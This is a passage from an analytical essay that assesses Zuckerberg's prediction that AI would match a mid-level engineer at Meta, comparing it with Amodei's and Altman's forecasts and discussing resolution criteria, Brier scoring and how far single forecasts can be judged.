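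Meta's engineering habits may also have made agents less useful. *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026) reports that in 2022 Meta had surprisingly little automated testing or documentation compared with other large technology firms. Coding agents find their mistakes largely by running tests, and they rely on documentation to learn why a system works as it does. If Meta still had little of either in 2026, agents would have done worse there than at a company with more of both.

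These problems make the figures poor evidence about the limits of agents in general. The same problems are a much weaker defense of the deployment reading, which concerns what an AI would actually do at Meta, because a human mid-level engineer also has to work with thin documentation, worried colleagues and managers who change their minds.

### What Zuckerberg admitted, and what has happened since

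In a June 2026 memo, Zuckerberg acknowledged mistakes in the restructuring. He wrote that creating new roles had let Meta shrink teams knowing it "could transfer some people back" if it had cut too far, and he repeated that he expected no more company-wide layoffs that year (News Times' *Zuckerberg says Meta made mistakes in AI workforce shift* (2026)). Meta later let some reassigned engineers return to their old teams.

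He went further at a staff meeting on 2 July, according to a recording Reuters heard. He said the development of AI agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least the previous four months. He also said that executives had misjudged the timing of the changes and that their bets on the new structure had not yet "come to fruition". He expected more significant benefits within three to six months, between early October 2026 and early January 2027.

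This was an admission only that agents had fallen short of a very optimistic forecast. Some agents, such as OpenAI's, still improved quickly that year. Zuckerberg may have been right about how quickly agents were improving but wrong about how soon Meta could reorganise itself around them.

Zuckerberg was more upbeat with investors four weeks later. He said AI was helping teams develop products faster and named three new apps: Instagram Instants, Forum and Seller (Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026)). Neither he nor Li updated the output-per-engineer figure in their prepared remarks. Li listed payments for other companies' AI tokens among the main causes of rising costs, alongside pay, infrastructure and legal charges. Zuckerberg had correctly told Rogan that an AI engineer would be very expensive at first.

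Meta had 75,472 employees at the end of June, including about 8,000 who were leaving. Without them, and before any new hiring, the total is roughly 67,500, about 14% below the end of 2025. The reduction came in the year in which Zuckerberg had predicted dramatic change. Meta was still recruiting AI specialists, though, and had moved thousands of existing staff into work on AI. For many of the engineers who stayed, the immediate effect of AI was a different job at the company, often one they considered worse.

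In October, *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) described how Meta's engineers had adopted a new way of working to build Forum, an app for conversations in Facebook groups. A finished app is better evidence than a count of code changes. But Meta chose which project to write about, and agents can work more easily on a new app than on systems that engineers have been changing for 20 years.

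Zuckerberg said in the third-quarter results that Meta was seeing "velocity across the board" (Meta (2026)). Repeating Bosworth's two counts for the second half of 2026 would be a better test of whether the benefits he promised in July have arrived.

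## How the prediction works as a test of automation forecasts

Even complete records from Meta might not settle whether Zuckerberg's prediction came true, because he never said what would count. He said "probably" without giving a probability, and his words "effectively" and "sort of" don't specify how closely the AI had to match a mid-level engineer. Other executives made forecasts about AI and programming in 2025, some with numbers and deadlines, and people argued over those too.

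### Questions an outsider could check

"Probably" could mean 55% or 90%. It may also express doubt only about the year, since someone certain that an AI engineer will arrive might still say "probably in 2025". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* similarly raises the question of what probability Anthropic means by phrases such as "we expect" in its forecast of extremely capable AI.

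A resolution criterion removes most of this vagueness. It is a rule, fixed in advance, for which observations would make a forecast true or false. The table has one for each reading. The thresholds are arbitrary, but anyone who had written them down in January 2025 could not have adjusted them later to fit events.

| Reading | Question | Rule for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | By 31 December 2025, did an AI exist with a mid-level engineer's coding and problem-solving ability? | Independent testers give 50 ordinary week-long projects to the best agent on the market at that date, and the same projects to mid-level engineers. Reviewers who don't know who did the work accept the agent's at least 90% as often. Cost doesn't matter |
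| Deployment | By that date, was such an AI doing a mid-level engineer's work inside Meta? | By 30 June 2026, Meta, or a news organisation citing its internal records, identifies at least three teams where agents finished whole projects in 2025 with no more supervision than a mid-level engineer gets |
| Replacement | By that date, did Meta need fewer mid-level engineers because AI did their work? | The number of E4 engineers fell by at least 5% during 2025, and Meta's statements or internal records attribute the fall mainly to AI doing their work |

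Making the question checkable introduces a weakness in each rule. The capability test excludes any AI that a company kept private, though Zuckerberg's wording would include it. Under the deployment rule, the answer is "no" if Meta used such agents but nobody reported it. The replacement rule depends on Meta's explanation for job cuts, and a company that cuts jobs to pay for data centres may prefer to credit AI. Meta would also have to disclose how many E4 engineers it has.

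### How the choice of reading changes the score

Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score for a single forecast is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. If Zuckerberg's "probably" means 70%, he scores 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it did not. If it means 90%, the two scores are 0.01 and 0.81.

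Suppose, for illustration, that the answer was yes to the capability question and no to the replacement question. An admirer could then score the prediction on capability and give it 0.09, much better than a coin toss, while a critic could score it on replacement and give it 0.49, much worse than a coin toss.

The critic would also be making a mistake about probability, because the replacement reading is the stronger claim and a consistent forecaster has to think it less likely. Someone might put 70% on capability, 40% on deployment and 5% on replacement. If replacement didn't happen, the 5% forecast would get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0025. Zuckerberg's words therefore don't support scoring him as if he had put 70% on replacement.

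### The April 2025 forecast

In late April 2025, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "sometime in the next 12 to 18 months" AI would write most of the code "going toward these efforts". That put the deadline between late April and late October 2026. The episode's title, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, applies the forecast to the whole company. But Zuckerberg had just described a coding agent and an AI research agent meant to advance "Llama research specifically", so "these efforts" most naturally means work on Meta's AI models. Mauran's *Mark Zuckerberg wants AI to do half of Meta's coding by 2026* reports a broader forecast he made at LlamaCon, Meta's conference for AI developers.

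The forecast window has closed, but Meta does not seem to have published a measured share for either kind of code. The nearest evidence is a set of internal targets that Business Insider obtained. Meta's Scalable Machine Learning division, which builds AI infrastructure, aimed for 50% to 80% AI-assisted code, according to People Matters. Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* quotes a senior engineering manager there as saying in the document, "We are not tracking this via metrics." "AI-assisted" may include autocomplete, which Zuckerberg had excluded from his forecast. The targets can't confirm the forecast, though it may well have come true.

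Engadget compared the January and April forecasts and complained that "the goal posts have moved". It argued that Zuckerberg had said in January that agents able to replace most programmers were within reach, but less than five months later had put them off until mid-2026 at the earliest.

Engineering ability and share of the code are different quantities, so an agent could match a mid-level engineer in December 2025 but not write most of a team's code until the following summer, once people had learned to use it. Zuckerberg had also told Rogan in January that AI engineers would build much of Meta's code "over time". In April he gave a date for something similar, which made his forecast easier to check. Engadget's suspicion still has some basis, because with eight months of 2025 left, Zuckerberg told Patel that "today you have good autocomplete" and described agents that outdo "the average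 very good person on the team" as still to come.

### Amodei's 90%

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a bolder forecast on 10 March 2025. He said "I think we'll be there in three to six months" about a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, which meant by September at the latest. He said AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. Programmers would still need to specify what the software should do and make the main design decisions, he cautioned, according to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025). IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disagreed that week and expected AI to write 20% to 30% of code, according to *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025).

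Amodei gave a number and a deadline, but he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. Six months later, The Information, a technology news site, asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly scoring exercise on the forum LessWrong, called the forecast "false in the relevant sense" because the number of lines is not a relevant measure.

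Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published about seven months after Amodei's forecast, is the most careful assessment of it. Redwood, an AI safety research group, chose a charitable reading that covered only Anthropic's code, and mainly counted lines that staff merged into shared codebases. It put AI's share at about 50%, with 90% on a minority of teams. Counting every useful throwaway script would bring the share closer to 90%. Redwood took Amodei's "three to six months" to suggest a median of about four and a half months, and so perhaps a 65% chance by month six. A miss at 65% gives a Brier score of 0.42.

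Redwood guessed that reaching 90% would actually take 9 to 15 months. In January 2026, the tenth month, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated, Fortune (2026) reported. This fits a delay of a few months. However, Redwood had judged an Anthropic employee's earlier claim of 90% to be false, and Cherny was no more precise about what his figure counted.

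Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) checked Amodei's forecast a year after he made it. It concluded that AI might well be writing 90% of all new code by then, but largely because people were using AI to make software that nobody would otherwise have written. If engineers keep writing 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 lines of new software, AI's share is 90% even though the engineers' output hasn't changed. Amodei later told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the 90% had come true "at least at some places" but was "a very weak criterion". He said people had thought he meant that companies would need 90% fewer engineers.

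### The forecasts about jobs

In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared AI to an intern who could work for a couple of hours, and said that "at some point" it would be like an experienced software engineer who could work for a couple of days (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *Call us whatever the hell you want*). Because this forecast has no date, it can never be proven wrong, though it could come true.

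Altman also warned that year that many jobs would disappear. In May 2026 he said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026). He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and he added that this might still happen.

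Amodei revised his forecast less completely than Altman did. In May 2025 he said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years (Fortune (2026)). He repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs in January 2026, but by May 2026 he was describing a milder possibility, in which AI automates 90% of a job and the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time, making them ten times as productive. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, treated both men as admitting they had been wrong. That is fair to Altman, but Amodei warned in the same conversation that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "big disruption". That month his co-founder Chris Olah still spoke of "a real possibility" of displacement on a very large scale, according to Axios'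 *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. This counts against a fast version of Amodei's forecast, but the forecast's five-year period runs until May 2030.

### Incentives and inside knowledge

Engadget called predictions like Zuckerberg's "at best, advertisements". Executives do gain from bold forecasts, but they may also gain from milder ones. In *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) suggested that Amodei may have softened his tone because of new evidence, or because alarming people was politically risky while Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Rogelberg noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. If self-interest can explain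 the alarming forecast and the reassuring one equally well, it doesn't help much in deciding which is accurate.

Zuckerberg knew most about Meta's own work, and some of the agents that later impressed Meta's leaders came from Anthropic. This weakens the usual defence of executives' forecasts, which is that executives see unreleased work. People without his access also forecast some of 2025's AI progress quite well. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, predicted AI progress in 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the test of bug fixes and small features, was 88%, and the actual best was 80.9%. They did much worse on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion annualised when the figure was $30.4 billion.

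Benchmark scores follow published trends, which may be why outsiders could predict them. But the respondents were not typical outsiders, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

Taylor's results look worse for optimists. Of six forecasts made in 2025 about that year, Taylor judged five false or probably false. The sixth came from Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, who had predicted that AI would fail most of a set of hard tasks. Taylor used a convenience sample of forecasts, and warned that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect fast progress. The list omits Zuckerberg's January prediction and includes his April one under 2026, without a verdict.

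### Late or wrong

When a forecast's date passes without the predicted result, sceptics tend to conclude that the trend was never real, while defenders tend to say it is running late. A delay of a few months matters little to a student choosing a career, but it matters a great deal to a company that has scheduled layoffs around the forecast, as Meta did with Project OT. If defenders set no limit on the delay, the forecast can never be shown to be wrong.

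Asking forecasters for probabilities by several dates would separate the two cases. Suppose an optimist gives an event a 70% chance by the end of 2025, 90% by 2026 and 95% by 2027, while a sceptic gives 5%, 10% and 15%. If it happens in 2026, the optimist's Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.49, 0.01 and 0.0025, a total of about 0.50. The sceptic's are 0.0025, 0.81 and about 0.72, a total of about 1.54, so the sceptic does better for 2025 but worse overall.

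### From ability to changes in work

Another argument is that AI may be able to do a job long before companies reorganise around it. Amodei gave Patel a sequence of steps: AI writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them, then does 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, then all of today's tasks, and only later does demand for engineers fall by 90%. Zuckerberg gave Patel the example of Meta's advertising team, which had tried to automate coming up with experiments, but whose staff already had more good ideas than they had computing power or users to test them on. Generating ideas faster was therefore of little use until the AI's ideas were better than the best human ones.

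Patel thought that people often used slow adoption as an excuse for weak models. He argued that companies hire people all the time despite the trouble, and that an AI should be easier to take on than a new employee because it can read a company's entire message history in minutes and an employer can copy one that already works well. Amodei answered that large companies still adopt new tools months after individual developers do, because their lawyers and security staff must approve them first.

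Both have a point, but Amodei's answer is weaker for Meta than for most companies. Meta builds its own tools, employs thousands of people who can adapt them, and had a chief executive who wanted agents in use. If agents had matched mid-level engineers by late 2025, one would expect to see the effects at Meta sooner than at a bank.

### How much one forecast can show

A forecaster who says 70% should be wrong three times in ten, so a single miss is weak evidence of bad judgment. Suppose a careful forecaster's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time and a boastful one's only 40%. If a forecaster seems equally likely at first to be either, then after one miss they are twice as likely to be boastful as careful (0.6 / 0.3). After five independent misses in a row, they are 32 times as likely to be boastful. A single hit makes them only 1.75 times as likely to be careful as boastful.

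Even over many forecasts, a forecaster's success rate depends on how the grader treats predictions that were only partly right. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

Redwood worried that scoring forecasts harshly would lead executives to stop making them or to make only vague ones. It asked them to predict, 3 to 12 months ahead, which engineering tasks AI could do alone and how much it would speed up engineers. The answers would reveal more about automation than the share of code AI writes, and a chief executive could give them publicly every year.
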